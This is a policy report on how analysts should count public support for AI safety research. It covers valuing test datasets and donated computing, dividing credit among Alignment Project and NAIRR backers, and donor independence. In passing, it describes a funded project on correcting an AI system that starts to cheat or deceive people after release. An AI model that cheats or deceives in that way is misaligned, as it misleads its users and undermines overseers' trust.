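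The mark-up covers other costs, such as equipment, and a return on the money invested. Suppose five people, each costing £80,000 a year, spent half a year building the test set. Their labour cost £200,000, and a mark-up of 2.1 gives a value of £420,000. If £20,000 of that is the assumed return, a spending tally should leave it out, because the agency didn't pay it to anyone. That leaves the £400,000 in the example.

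The handbook explicitly values free government data at cost, though it notes that the data may be worth far more to the public. The test set therefore has the same value whether five teams or 5,000 download it.

Improving a dataset's quality also counts as producing data, so the £20,000 the agency spent on cleaning would be part of the asset's value. Analysing the data would be a separate research cost and would not add to that value. For example, a safety team might spend £100,000 running the test set on new models and studying the results.

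National accounts spread the value of data over the years people use them. Where a country has no better information, ISWGNA recommends assuming an average life of five years. At a steady rate, the £400,000 would then lose about £80,000 in value each year. A tally of yearly spending should instead record the full £400,000 when the agency spends it, as it would for a grant.

The new standard also generally records training data separately from the AI software trained on them, since other developers could use the same data. If a government pays for a collection of text and then for a model trained on it, an analyst can count both, but must not include the cost of the text again in the cost of the model.

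### Safety data and general data

Safety researchers can find a use for almost any data, so a count of public support needs a rule for which datasets to include. Statisticians face a similar problem in deciding which data collection counts as research and development. According to ISWGNA, the Frascati Manual includes data collection only if it is "solely or primarily" for research and development.

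The same test works well here. The whole public cost of a dataset should count if its producer made it solely or primarily for AI safety research. For general data, only the extra cost of adapting them for safety research should count. The £400,000 test set would count in full, even though only five of its 200 users are safety teams.

The safety share of computer time depends on who used the hours. Test sets follow a different rule because product teams can download them without leaving less for safety teams. But a test set that no safety researcher uses has not supported safety research, so an analyst should list its cost separately, as with idle reserved time.

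Under a test based on purpose, an agency can call any dataset a safety dataset, so an analyst should check what the designers set out to measure. AgentHarm and RealityTest pass easily. DARPA's tools pass if safety includes defending AI systems against attack. A broad count would include the FDA's methods for testing medical AI but not its insole recordings.

Dolma is general data because it is mainly meant for training language models. NAIRR may also have made little difference to researchers' access to it, since the Allen Institute introduced it in 2023, before the pilot began, according to an institute statement that NSF published. Listing a dataset on another website may help people find it, but doesn't justify counting its production cost as new support.

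The ten datasets that NSF chose for NAIRR in 2025 are general too. They include sonar images of shipwrecks, simulations of turbulence and microscope images of cells, according to NSF. Two concern software security: PatchDB, a collection of fixes for security flaws, and SecureChain, which maps how programs depend on one another. A safety team might use them to test whether an AI model can find weaknesses in software, but NSF selected all ten datasets to help people learn AI skills. In its *Dear Colleague Letter*, NSF asked applicants about uses, documentation, user support and data policies, and included no separate category for AI safety.

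AISI's materials pass the purpose test. But AISI staff built much of Inspect, so anyone who includes the institute's budget in a tally should describe Inspect without adding a separate amount for it, because that would count some of the same spending twice.

### Evidence of use

Download counts are the easiest evidence to find, but they can be very misleading. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* shows 115.5 million downloads of Inspect, including 3.7 million in the previous 30 days. These figures include automated traffic, such as a company's computers installing a fresh copy every time they check a program. Valuing each download at £1 would make Inspect worth over £115 million, far more than AISI's entire yearly funding.

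AgentHarm's figures are lower. In March 2025, Hugging Face's *UK AI Safety Institute* page showed about 1,770 downloads, which on this site normally means downloads in the past month. The number of teams using the dataset could be lower or higher, because one researcher may download it many times or share one copy with twenty colleagues.

Statements from users are better evidence. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own testing software. It said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". If building them would have taken two engineers three months, with each costing £100,000 a year, Inspect saved Apollo about £50,000. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect and contributes to the code. AISI published both examples to promote Inspect, so they probably show it at its best, but changing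 the software behind all its new tests is a serious commitment for a safety group.

The US government is still working out how to track the use of its data. NSF's *Democratizing data* describes a pilot that studied how research publications use public datasets. Mathematica's *Data Usage Platform (DUP) Final Report* (2025) presents a prototype that uses AI to gather figures on data use across agencies and show them on a dashboard. Searching publications would find a university team that names a dataset in a paper, but not a company that uses the same dataset privately.

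Test materials also need upkeep to stay useful. Armory's original online repository is now only for teams in DARPA's programme, and its developers had not updated it for more than two years when Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, last checked. Outside researchers therefore need a newer replacement. By contrast, AISI released a new version of Inspect Evals on 23 November 2026 (AI Security Institute, *inspect-evals*, 2026).

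The cost of public support includes upkeep, and national accounts also treat spending on updating data as investment. If an engineer costing £80,000 a year spent a quarter of their time maintaining the £400,000 test set, upkeep would cost £20,000 a year, or £100,000 over five years. That is a quarter of what the agency spent to build the test set.

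## Deciding whose contribution it is

The public share in the calculation depends on who paid, and several organisations often claim the same support. Suppose a company donates cloud credits worth £100,000 to a safety project. A public agency chooses the project and adds a £60,000 grant, and a university employs the researcher and pays £40,000 of the salary. All three can truthfully announce that they support a £200,000 project, so an analyst who adds up their announcements will record £600,000 of support.

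Deciding whose contribution to count is a problem for the Alignment Project, which AISI leads. The project funds research on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Its backers include governments, companies, charities and investors, who provide money, cloud credits and expert help.

### What the backers gave

The fund launched on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and private investment for companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also supply computing.

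By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department had joined, along with several charities and investors. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications, and the fund supported 60 projects, about one for every thirteen applications. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average award was £450,000.

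In this table, "unknown" means that the coalition's main announcements and application documents don't give the figure.

| Backer | Amount | Form | Inside the £27 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government bodies (AISI, UKRI, ARIA) | Unknown | Cash grants and AISI staff time; rest unknown | Unknown for staff time |
| Canadian government, through CIFAR | C$1 million (about £0.55 million) | Cash grants | Probably |
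| Australian government | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | Grant | Yes |
| AWS | Up to £5 million | Cloud credits | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Unknown | Computing | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Charities and investors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **All backers** | **More than £27 million** | **Cash share unknown** | – |

ARIA is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds ambitious research. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs Canada's main safety research programme.

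OpenAI and Canada together account for about £6.2 million of the £27 million. The AWS credits might account for another £5 million, which leaves between £15.9 million and £20.9 million with no named payer. The governments' share could therefore be from 2 per cent, if only Canada's money is public, to 79 per cent, if everything except OpenAI's grant is. It must be above 2 per cent, because AISI funds some projects directly.

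It is also unclear how much researchers have received. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as "available". In March Narayan told Parliament that the consortium was distributing "up to" that amount. The UK AI Security Institute's later page *The Alignment Project* states that the first round awarded more than £27 million. Money that has been awarded may not have been paid yet, since the fund normally pays grants monthly, after the work is done.

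The £27 million is also not a yearly figure. Most projects were to last between six months and two years, and a second round was to follow that summer, according to both February announcements. A similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to AISI's later page, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Entering £27 million for every year from 2025 would soon overstate the support several times over.

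### Whether the AWS credits are in the total

The official documents are inconsistent about whether the original £15 million included the AWS credits. The Government of Canada (2025) described a £15.9 million investment from a coalition that included AWS, which suggests the credits were included. But Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, put the fund at over £15 million and listed the credits among what it would provide "in addition".

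The UK AI Security Institute's guidance for applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), gives some support to Davidson's version. It lists £15 million for distribution to research proposals and, in a separate answer, mentions a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers". That wording would be natural if the computing were additional to the £15 million, but a single budget could also cover both. The British launch announcement is consistent with either reading.

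If the £15 million included the credits, as little as £10 million was left for everything else. If it did not, the whole package was worth up to £20 million, and the cash available at launch could have been 50 per cent higher than under the first reading. The private investment belongs in neither a total for grants nor one for donated computing, because investors receive part of a company in return.

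Even a clear figure for cash would not show how much was left for salaries. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, allows teams to charge cloud computing to their grants, so some of the cash probably paid for computer time. Teams can't charge contributions in kind, so a laboratory that received £50,000 in free credits could not also claim that amount from its grant for the same computing.

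### One award in several announcements

The Canadian government announced its C$1 million contribution to the fund in July 2025 and reserved it for Canadian research. Seven months later, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced four Canadian projects. Both announcements appear to refer to the same million dollars, but an analyst working from headlines could easily record two contributions.

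The four projects each receive C$165,000 for one year, a total of C$660,000, and may get a second year. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than the C$1 million Canada promised. The promised amount is therefore a poor estimate of what the four teams have received so far.

The projects also appear in more than one count. CIFAR includes them among the 16 in its own safety programme, and AISI presumably includes them among its 60. Adding the two programmes' totals gives 76 projects, but only 72 are distinct.

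One of the four belongs to Linglong Kong, a statistician at the University of Alberta. Kong's team is testing whether further training can reliably correct an AI system that starts to cheat or deceive people after its release. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta where Kong is a fellow, also announced the award. An analyst who combined lists from AISI, CIFAR and Amii could therefore count the same C$165,000 three times. To prevent this, the analyst could record each award once, under its title and lead researcher, and list the organisations that claim it alongside.

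Kong's team also receives computing and expert support. The Canadian money doesn't necessarily pay for either, so the project may have a Canadian grant, an American company's credits and a British adviser.

### Four rules for dividing the credit

One rule is to **credit whoever bears the cost** of each item. In the opening example, the company gets credit for £100,000, the agency for £60,000 and the university for £40,000. The total is £200,000, with nothing counted twice. The company's figure would be lower if the analyst valued the credits at what they cost the company instead of at list price.

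Under the rule, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project and Canada contributed £0.55 million. The British government's share of the £27 million is unknown but can't exceed about £20.9 million. Its staff time should count as well. AISI researchers helped the shortlisted teams improve their proposals over several weeks. If each of the 101 teams received three days of help from a researcher who costs £100,000 a year, the help was worth about £138,000 in total.

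People inside the coalition should be able to trace costs to individual projects. Each funding agreement is between the host organisation and the funder or funders of that project, and applicants must declare any money from elsewhere. However, AISI's February announcement does not show which backers paid for each of the 60 awards.

One rule is to **credit whoever chooses the projects**, on the argument that this choice determines what the money achieves. A company's credits might have gone to marketing software if a public agency had not directed them to safety research. In the opening example, the full £200,000 would count as the agency's contribution.

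For the Alignment Project, this rule could credit the British government with nearly all of the £27 million and OpenAI with nothing, even though the funders share control. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the institute may set their own grant terms. Canada also restricted its money to Canadian research. A worse defect for anyone measuring public spending is that a government could raise its recorded support by £5 million without spending anything, just by choosing who gets a company's credits.

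The analyst can treat the fund as a single pot and split the cost of every project in proportion to what each backer put in. Each backer's total for the whole fund is the same as under the first rule, but the figures for individual projects can be very different. Suppose a government and a company each put £100,000 into a fund, and one project uses £20,000 of the government's money and £80,000 of the company's. The government paid 20 per cent of that project's cost, but this rule would credit it with 50 per cent.

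OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21 per cent of £27 million, so a proportional split would credit it with about £93,000 of an average award. Canada would be credited with only 2 per cent of Kong's project, although CIFAR reports the project as one of its own. Splitting is therefore a reasonable fallback only when nobody can trace the money.

**Government should get credit only for the support it caused.** Testing for this, known as additionality, means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the government. If the company in the opening example would have given £70,000 in credits to safety researchers anyway, the agency caused only £30,000 of that donation. The same test applies to the agency's own £60,000, because a charity might have paid for the project instead.

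On additionality, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. At £450,000 each, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. Good projects may well have been waiting, since 41 shortlisted proposals received nothing, but reviewers could have rejected many of those on quality.

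Whether the British government caused OpenAI's contribution is a separate question. OpenAI says it chose AISI partly because the institute already had a grant process and a large pool of reviewed proposals. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept the money, the government caused £5.6 million of extra funding. If the company would have given it to independent researchers by another route, the government caused no extra funding, though it may have improved the choice of projects.

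The size of the field is weak evidence that the fund as a whole added to what charities would have supported. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of this work and also Transformer's main funder, spent about $12 million (£9 million) on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, a third of the Alignment Project's total. Charities could have supported some of the 60 projects, but to support them all they would have had to spend much more.

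Additionality figures also can't be added into a total, because several organisations can each be necessary for the same result. If the project in the opening example needed the credits, the grant and the salary to go ahead, each of the three contributors caused the whole £200,000. Adding their contributions gives £600,000, the same wrong figure we get by adding the announcements.

| Rule | British government's credit | OpenAI's credit | Missing information |
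|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | At most £20.9 million, plus staff time | £5.6 million | What each government paid |
| Who controls selection | Up to about £27 million | None, if it had no say | How far other funders scored and chose projects |
| Split by cost | At most 77% of every project | 21% of every project | What each government paid |
| Only what government caused | Unknown | Not covered by this rule | What the backers would otherwise have done |

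Crediting whoever bears the cost is best for a tally of public spending, because it is the only one of the four options that both avoids double counting and shows who paid for each project. Additionality is more useful for deciding whether to continue a scheme, and the analyst can report it separately as a range.

### A precedent from development aid

Governments that give development aid have faced the same problem. They often use public money to attract private lenders to projects in poorer countries, and several public bodies may want credit for attracting the same loan. The OECD measures this "mobilised" private finance with a different formula for each type of deal.

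Syndicated loans, in which a group of lenders finances one borrower, are the closest match to a coalition with a lead organisation. The formula for these loans credits half of the private money to the public body that arranged the loan. It divides the other half among all the public lenders, including the arranger, in proportion to what they lent.

Suppose private banks lend £60 million to a solar power company. A public development bank arranges the deal and lends £30 million, and a second public lender provides £10 million. The arranger gets credit for £52.5 million of the private money, which is £30 million for arranging the loan plus three-quarters of the remaining £30 million. The second lender gets credit for the other £7.5 million, so no private money is counted twice.

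The same formula could divide the credit for OpenAI's £5.6 million. This example uses an invented figure of £9.45 million for the British government's own money in the Alignment Project, and assumes that Canada's £0.55 million was the only other public money. Britain would be credited with £2.8 million for arranging the fund and 94.5 per cent of the other £2.8 million, about £5.45 million in all. Canada would be credited with the remaining £0.15 million.

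The OECD keeps mobilised finance separate from aid, and a tally of public support for AI safety research should do the same. Britain's entry would show £9.45 million of public money and, on a separate line, £5.45 million of mobilised company money. Adding the two amounts would credit Britain with £14.9 million, over a third of which OpenAI paid.

The method generally assumes that public involvement brought in the private money, without testing what each lender would have done otherwise. This makes it practical, but it counts a bank's loan as mobilised even if the bank would have lent anyway. Applied to AI safety, it would also count money from a company that had already decided to fund alignment research. An analyst who borrows the formula should therefore describe the result as money raised alongside government, and say that government caused the funding only where there is evidence that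 it did.

### Public and industry shares of NAIRR

The American scheme raises the question on a larger scale. UIDP's *NAIRR and Beyond* (2025) puts NSF's investment in the NAIRR Pilot at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. UIDP is a membership group that connects universities with companies. Holten Stringer, an executive at the lobbying firm Van Scoyoc Associates, wrote the article and cites no source for either figure.

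The sentence that contains them is also ambiguous, because "annually" could apply to both amounts or only to industry's. The public share changes considerably with the reading:

| Reading | Public | Industry | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures are yearly | $30 million | $80 million | 27% |
| NSF's figure covers the two-year pilot; industry's is yearly | $30 million | $160 million | 16% |
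| NSF's figure covers the pilot; partners gave the $57.25 million they pledged in dollars | $30 million | $57.25 million | 34% |
| Both figures are yearly, plus $50 million a year for existing federal machines (invented) | $80 million | $80 million | 50% |

The pledges in NSF's list add up to well under $160 million, even with the donated GPU-hours included at a market price. Contributions that the list leaves unpriced might explain the gap, as might a generous valuation. The article doesn't explain how the companies' help was priced.

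The last row matters most because NSF built the pilot largely on supercomputers it was already funding. If the $30 million covers only new spending, it leaves out most of the public computing that researchers used, and a low public share would then reflect which costs were counted.

Under the selection rule, nearly everything would count as the government's contribution, because staff from NAIRR's participating sites review the applications. Under the additionality rule, much less could count, because the companies might have given some of the same credits to universities through their own programmes, and the federal supercomputers would have served other researchers if NAIRR had never existed.

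Crediting industry with a large share of NAIRR makes the program look like a bargain for taxpayers, which helps anyone asking Congress to continue it. It could also support an argument that companies are already meeting the need. Stringer's article encourages readers to take part in NAIRR and to press for small businesses to be included. The figures need a source before they can go into a tally, though the article's advocacy doesn't make them wrong.

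### Donors' interests and independence

A company's money could affect the research even if the credit is divided correctly. OpenAI sells the kind of AI systems that Alignment Project researchers study. A finding that developers can't reliably control such systems might strengthen the case for regulating OpenAI, while a cheap new safeguard would help the company. AWS has a weaker interest, since researchers who learn to use its cloud may later become customers.

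A donor can influence research without rejecting unwelcome projects. It could favour topics close to its own work or attach conditions to publication. Researchers might also avoid criticising a company whose money they hope to receive again.

OpenAI itself says that its funding does not influence the selection process. The timetable supports this for the first round, since applications closed on 10 September 2025 and AISI planned to announce its decisions in November, three months before OpenAI's grant became public. However, OpenAI may have been negotiating with AISI well before the grant became public. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer the grant.

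The fund has safeguards that don't rely on donors' assurances. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) who help applicants can't sit on the final assessment panel, which keeps them from promoting projects they helped write. AISI also considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

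However, the same guidance lets every funder review and score applications by its own criteria. Restrictions on publication can also vary by funder, and AISI advises researchers to check any requirements with their funder before releasing results. A company that paid for a project could therefore have more say over it than OpenAI appears to have, judging by its statement.

Some of the fund's expert advisers also have ties to AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. Those with ties include Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who was on OpenAI's board when the fund launched, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. Kolter became an adviser before OpenAI became a backer, so the company's grant did not secure his role. People with the right expertise often have such ties, and the ties do not show that an adviser favoured a company.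 The advisers also include academics and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research.

AISI has its own reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, because it depends on their voluntary cooperation to test unreleased models. A grant adds to that dependence. Public selection gives researchers some distance from the companies, but it doesn't make the fund wholly independent of them.

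An industry-run fund is less independent of its donors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic donors, paid for the AI Safety Fund, which supports research on frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which those four companies founded, took over.

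AISI could make OpenAI's assurance much easier to check by publishing who paid for each of the 60 projects, which funders scored it, and any conditions on publishing the results. Outsiders could then see whether the projects OpenAI funded were less likely than the rest to examine the company's own models.

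## Adding in-kind support to a tally of public spending

An analyst who knows how much computer time safety researchers used, what it was worth and who paid for it still has to decide how to combine it with cash. The analyst can add it at market value, add only what it cost the public, report it beside the cash in its own units, or leave it out.

### Four ways to report a total

Suppose a government pays safety researchers £10 million in grants in one year and gives them two million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer. A company donates another million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour on the public machine costs the government £1.50, and renting a similar chip costs £2 an hour.

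| Option | Calculation | Total reported |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | £10 million + 3 million hours × £2 | £16 million |
| Cost to the public | £10 million + 2 million hours × £1.50 | £13 million |
| Own units | No conversion | £10 million, and 3 million GPU-hours |
| Leave it out | Cash only | £10 million |

Market value is the best guide to what researchers received, and it allows a fair comparison between a government that gives grants for renting chips and one that gives free time on its own machine. But the £16 million total overstates what the government spent, because a company provided £2 million of it and the government's own hours cost £1 million less than their market price. The total also depends heavily on the hourly price used. At £5 an hour, close to Amazon's list price after its 2025 cut, the same support would come to £25 million.

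Counting only the cost to the public avoids this, because the government did spend the £13 million, and the cost of all users' hours adds up to what it paid for the machine. The main weakness is that wasted capacity makes support look larger. If use of the machine fell by half, each hour would cost nearly twice as much, and the same two million hours would be counted as almost £6 million of support. This method also leaves out the company's donation unless the analyst lists it separately.

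Reporting computing hours beside the cash avoids having to choose a price for them. Operators can confirm the hours from their logs, and readers can apply whatever price suits their question. But hours are hard to add up, partly because some computing centres use their own units. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI assistants for scientific research, used one H100 on Jetstream2, an American research cloud that charges 128 "service units" for an hour of that chip. An allocation of 128,000 service units would cover only 1,000 GPU-hours. Readers who want a single number will also tend to quote only the cash.

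Leaving in-kind support out lets the whole tally come from payment records, which is the best reason to do it. Adding estimates could make the total less trustworthy, and figures for infrastructure spending already include the purchase of a public supercomputer. However, leaving out computer time values it at zero, which is certainly too low. Cash records have gaps too. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026 does not appear in the funder's public database.

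The main total in a tally of public spending is best based on cost to the public, with computer hours and any company donations listed separately. If a machine's cost hasn't been published, it is better to report its hours without a price than to use a market price, which would mix two measures in one total.

### What published tallies do

Tallies mostly count money. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, updated its bulletin on 1 November 2026. The summary table covers 13 funders and has columns for dollars donated, grants made and staff, but none for computer time or credits. The donations listed for 2025 total about $566 million, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving, though Manifund warns that some money may appear in more than one row. Manifund also mentions the Alignment Project's £27 million, which may include Amazon's cloud credits, so in-kind support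 can enter a cash tally unnoticed as part of a pooled fund.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025, lists compute among the things that research needs funding for, along with staff, equipment and office space. A tally of grants includes the cost of compute only when the laboratory pays for it.

### Buying a machine once and using it for years

A government pays for a supercomputer mostly at the start, but researchers use it for years. An analyst who records the purchase and then adds the full cost of the hours researchers use each year will count the purchase price twice, because the full cost of an hour already includes a share of it.

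Suppose a government buys a computer for £100 million and it lasts five years. Safety researchers use 4 per cent of its hours on average, though their share varies from year to year. This example leaves out running costs.

| Year | Safety's share of hours | Purchase recorded at once | Cost spread over use | Mistake: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | £4 million | £0.4 million | £4.4 million |
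| 2 | 4% | – | £0.8 million | £0.8 million |
| 3 | 6% | – | £1.2 million | £1.2 million |
| 4 | 6% | – | £1.2 million | £1.2 million |
| 5 | 2% | – | £0.4 million | £0.4 million |
| **Total** | **4%** | **£4 million** | **£4 million** | **£8 million** |

Recording the full price of a computer in the year it is bought matches government budgets and shows when ministers decided to spend the money. But the analyst has to guess how much of the computer's use will go to safety research before anyone has used it, and the tally then shows no support in the years when safety researchers used it most.

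Spreading the cost uses the actual share for each year. It also fits *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an older tally that tried to count money when the work took place instead of when a funder announced a grant. But the analyst has to assume how long the machine will last. If the government replaced it after four years, the cost should have been £25 million a year, and the earlier figures would be 20 per cent too low. Guessing the share in advance is a bigger problem, so spreading is better for a yearly tally of safety support. The analyst can mention the purchase in a note but should keep it out of the total.

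The grant for Isambard-AI provides a natural period over which to spread the machine's cost. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, a single grant running from October 2023 to December 2029 covers building the machine and operating it for five years, with an option to add a sixth. If the published £225 million is the amount of that grant, it already includes running costs, and the full cost of an hour at 80 per cent use would be about £1.18, not £1.54.

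Upgrades can also cause double counting. In 2024 NSF added $9.8 million to its funding for Delta and DeltaAI, partly to provide servers with more GPU memory, according to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*. An analyst who listed the $9.8 million as support for AI research and then added the full cost of Delta hours for NAIRR projects could count part of the upgrade twice.

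### Treating safety and capability alike

Counting computer time can greatly change how public spending on AI safety compares with public spending on making AI more capable, because capability research usually needs more computer time. In an invented example, safety research receives 10 in cash and 5 in kind, and capability research receives 100 in cash and 400 in compute. Capability research then receives 10 times as much as safety research in cash alone, but about 33 times as much when in-kind support is included.

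| What the analyst counts | Safety | Capability | Safety relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash on both sides | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| In-kind support for safety only | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| In-kind support on both sides | 15 | 500 | 3% |

The 15 per cent figure is wrong because it compares two different kinds of total. Even a careful analyst could easily make this mistake by dividing the hours that safety projects used by a published figure for AI spending. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American public investment in AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. That total counts contracts and grants, so it leaves out free hours on a public supercomputer. It also covers all AI work, so it would include any safety grants.

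A tally of cash can leave out a large amount of public compute for capability research. The Innovator call, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, offered time on AIRR but no cash to projects that would "expand AI capabilities". NAIRR supports similar work. According to Nvidia, a University of Michigan team built a family of AI models for chemistry on a 40-chip cluster from NAIRR and used another 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne. If the comparison includes AI for science, an analyst who counts the *Hubble* team's hours as safety support should also count the Michigan team's hours as capability support.

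The analyst should also value computer time on the same basis for safety and capability research. If they valued safety's computer time at a list price twice the cost used for capability, safety would have 20 against 500, or 4 per cent instead of 3. The same rules for dates and company donations should apply to both. Where nobody knows how much computer time capability research received, the only fair comparison is between cash amounts, with a warning that the true ratio of safety to capability support is probably lower.

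### A model entry for one project

A separate entry for each project would let readers recalculate the tally's total under any of the four options. *Hubble* is a good test because its team was unusually open in the paper about what it used.

The team, from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the text it used to train language models. It chose at random how often each item appeared, up to 256 times, and checked what the models had memorised. Models memorised a sensitive item less when the rest of the training text was larger, and could forget items that appeared only early in training. Developers could use both findings to protect personal information.

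| Field | Entry for *Hubble* |
|---|---|
| Award | NAIRR240294 |
| Resource | Eight servers with eight A100 chips each, on Nvidia's DGX Cloud; over 100 terabytes of storage from Hugging Face |
| Amount allocated | Total hours not published |
| Amount used | About 200,000 GPU-hours |
| Price method and date | H100 rental prices from 2026, adjusted for the A100's lower speed |
| Low value | $120,000 |
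| High value | $1.32 million |
| Safety label | Yes in a broad count, because of privacy; no in a narrow one |
| Payer | Nvidia for the chips, Hugging Face for storage, NSF for some technical support |
| Selector | NAIRR Pilot |
| Linked cash | NSF grant IIS-2403436; a gift from the USC-Amazon Center on Secure and Trusted Machine Learning |

The two values are far apart because both the price of an H100 hour and the amount of work an A100 does in comparison are uncertain. *AquiLLM* gives H100 prices of about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist cloud companies and $7 to $11 from the largest providers. An A100 might do 30 to 60 per cent as much work in an hour. The low value is 200,000 hours × 30 per cent × $2 = $120,000, and the high value is 200,000 hours × 60 per cent × $11 = $1.32 million. These prices are also too recent for the project, since the *Hubble* paper appeared in October 2025.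 An entry written when the project ended could have used prices from that time.

Nvidia's list price supports the high value. When the company launched DGX Cloud in 2023, it advertised eight chips starting at $36,999 a month, or about $6.30 per chip-hour. At that rate, the team's time was worth about $1.27 million. That is roughly 5 per cent of the $24 million in DGX Cloud computing that Nvidia pledged to NAIRR.

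Even the amount used depends on how it is counted. The paper describes 21 trained models and gives the hours for a short training run at each of two model sizes. Scaling those figures up for the longer runs suggests that the 21 models took about 126,000 GPU-hours. The other 74,000 or so may have gone on trial runs, tests or idle time. The team had the servers to itself, so nobody else could have used them while they were idle. A good entry would therefore specify whether "used" means the hours that programs ran or the hours that the team held the servers.

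The allocation is harder to reconstruct. Nvidia gave NAIRR projects at least four eight-chip servers for at least a month, or about 23,000 GPU-hours. That minimum is far below what the *Hubble* team used, so it doesn't help to estimate the team's allocation.

The payer field shows that some public money supported the donated chips. NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to help NAIRR researchers set up and run their work on DGX Cloud, according to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*. Mahidhar Tatineni, whom the *Hubble* team thanks for technical support, leads that grant. The university doesn't give the amount, and the grant also served other projects, so an analyst can name NSF as a payer but can't calculate its share.

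For this entry, a tally at market value would include $120,000 to $1.32 million for the computer time. A tally of public cost would include only the project's share of the San Diego grant, unless the government also paid Nvidia for the chips. A tally that records computer time in its own units would list 200,000 A100 GPU-hours. A cash tally would list only the NSF grant and the gift.

By contrast, a project on a public machine, such as the University of Utah's study of compressed language models on Delta, would have the full cost of its computing hours counted as public spending. But the university's announcement gives only the allocation, so the entry would leave the amount used and any linked cash grant blank.

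### What existing records hold

Operators, funders and researchers already record most of these fields, but in different places.

| Field | Allocation database | Grant record | Paper's acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Yes | No | Usually |
| Amount allocated | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Amount used | Yes, if the operator logs it by project | No | Sometimes |
| Price and value | Rarely | Cash only | Rarely |
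| Safety label | Only a description | Only a description | No |
| Payer | Sometimes | Yes, for cash | Usually |
| Selector | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| Linked cash grant | Rarely | The record itself | Usually |

Isambard-AI's managers planned to record much of this information for each project: a unique ID, lead researcher, start and end dates, capacity, description and users (STFC, 2024). UKRI or DSIT issues an ID when it grants the time, and the managers check that ID before they set up the project. This lets the managers, but not outsiders, connect a project to the decision to support it.

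Grant records cover cash awards. For example, AI Analytics, a website that copies federal award data, lists an NSF grant of $763,741 to New York University for research comparing how AI models and people process language. The record gives the award number, lead researcher, programme, amount and dates, but doesn't list any free computer time. If the team also had a NAIRR allocation, an analyst would have to look for it elsewhere.

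Matching grants to computer-time allocations by the lead researcher's name is unreliable, because one person may hold several grants and a student or colleague may have applied for the computer time. Papers are better evidence because a team often lists its allocation and grants together, as the *Hubble* team did. At 15 minutes per project, finding and matching the papers for NAIRR's 800 projects would take an analyst 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. Projects that never led to a paper would still be missing.

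Scheme operators could make the match almost automatic by asking applicants for the numbers of any grants that support the same work, and by publishing those numbers with the project's ID and final hours. They could leave out the list of users, which a tally doesn't need. Researchers would then have to cite the project's ID in their papers. NAIRR's award numbers already make this possible, but the acknowledgement that the University of Bristol asks Isambard-AI users to include has a reference number only for the whole machine. Adding the project's ID to it would take almost no effort.
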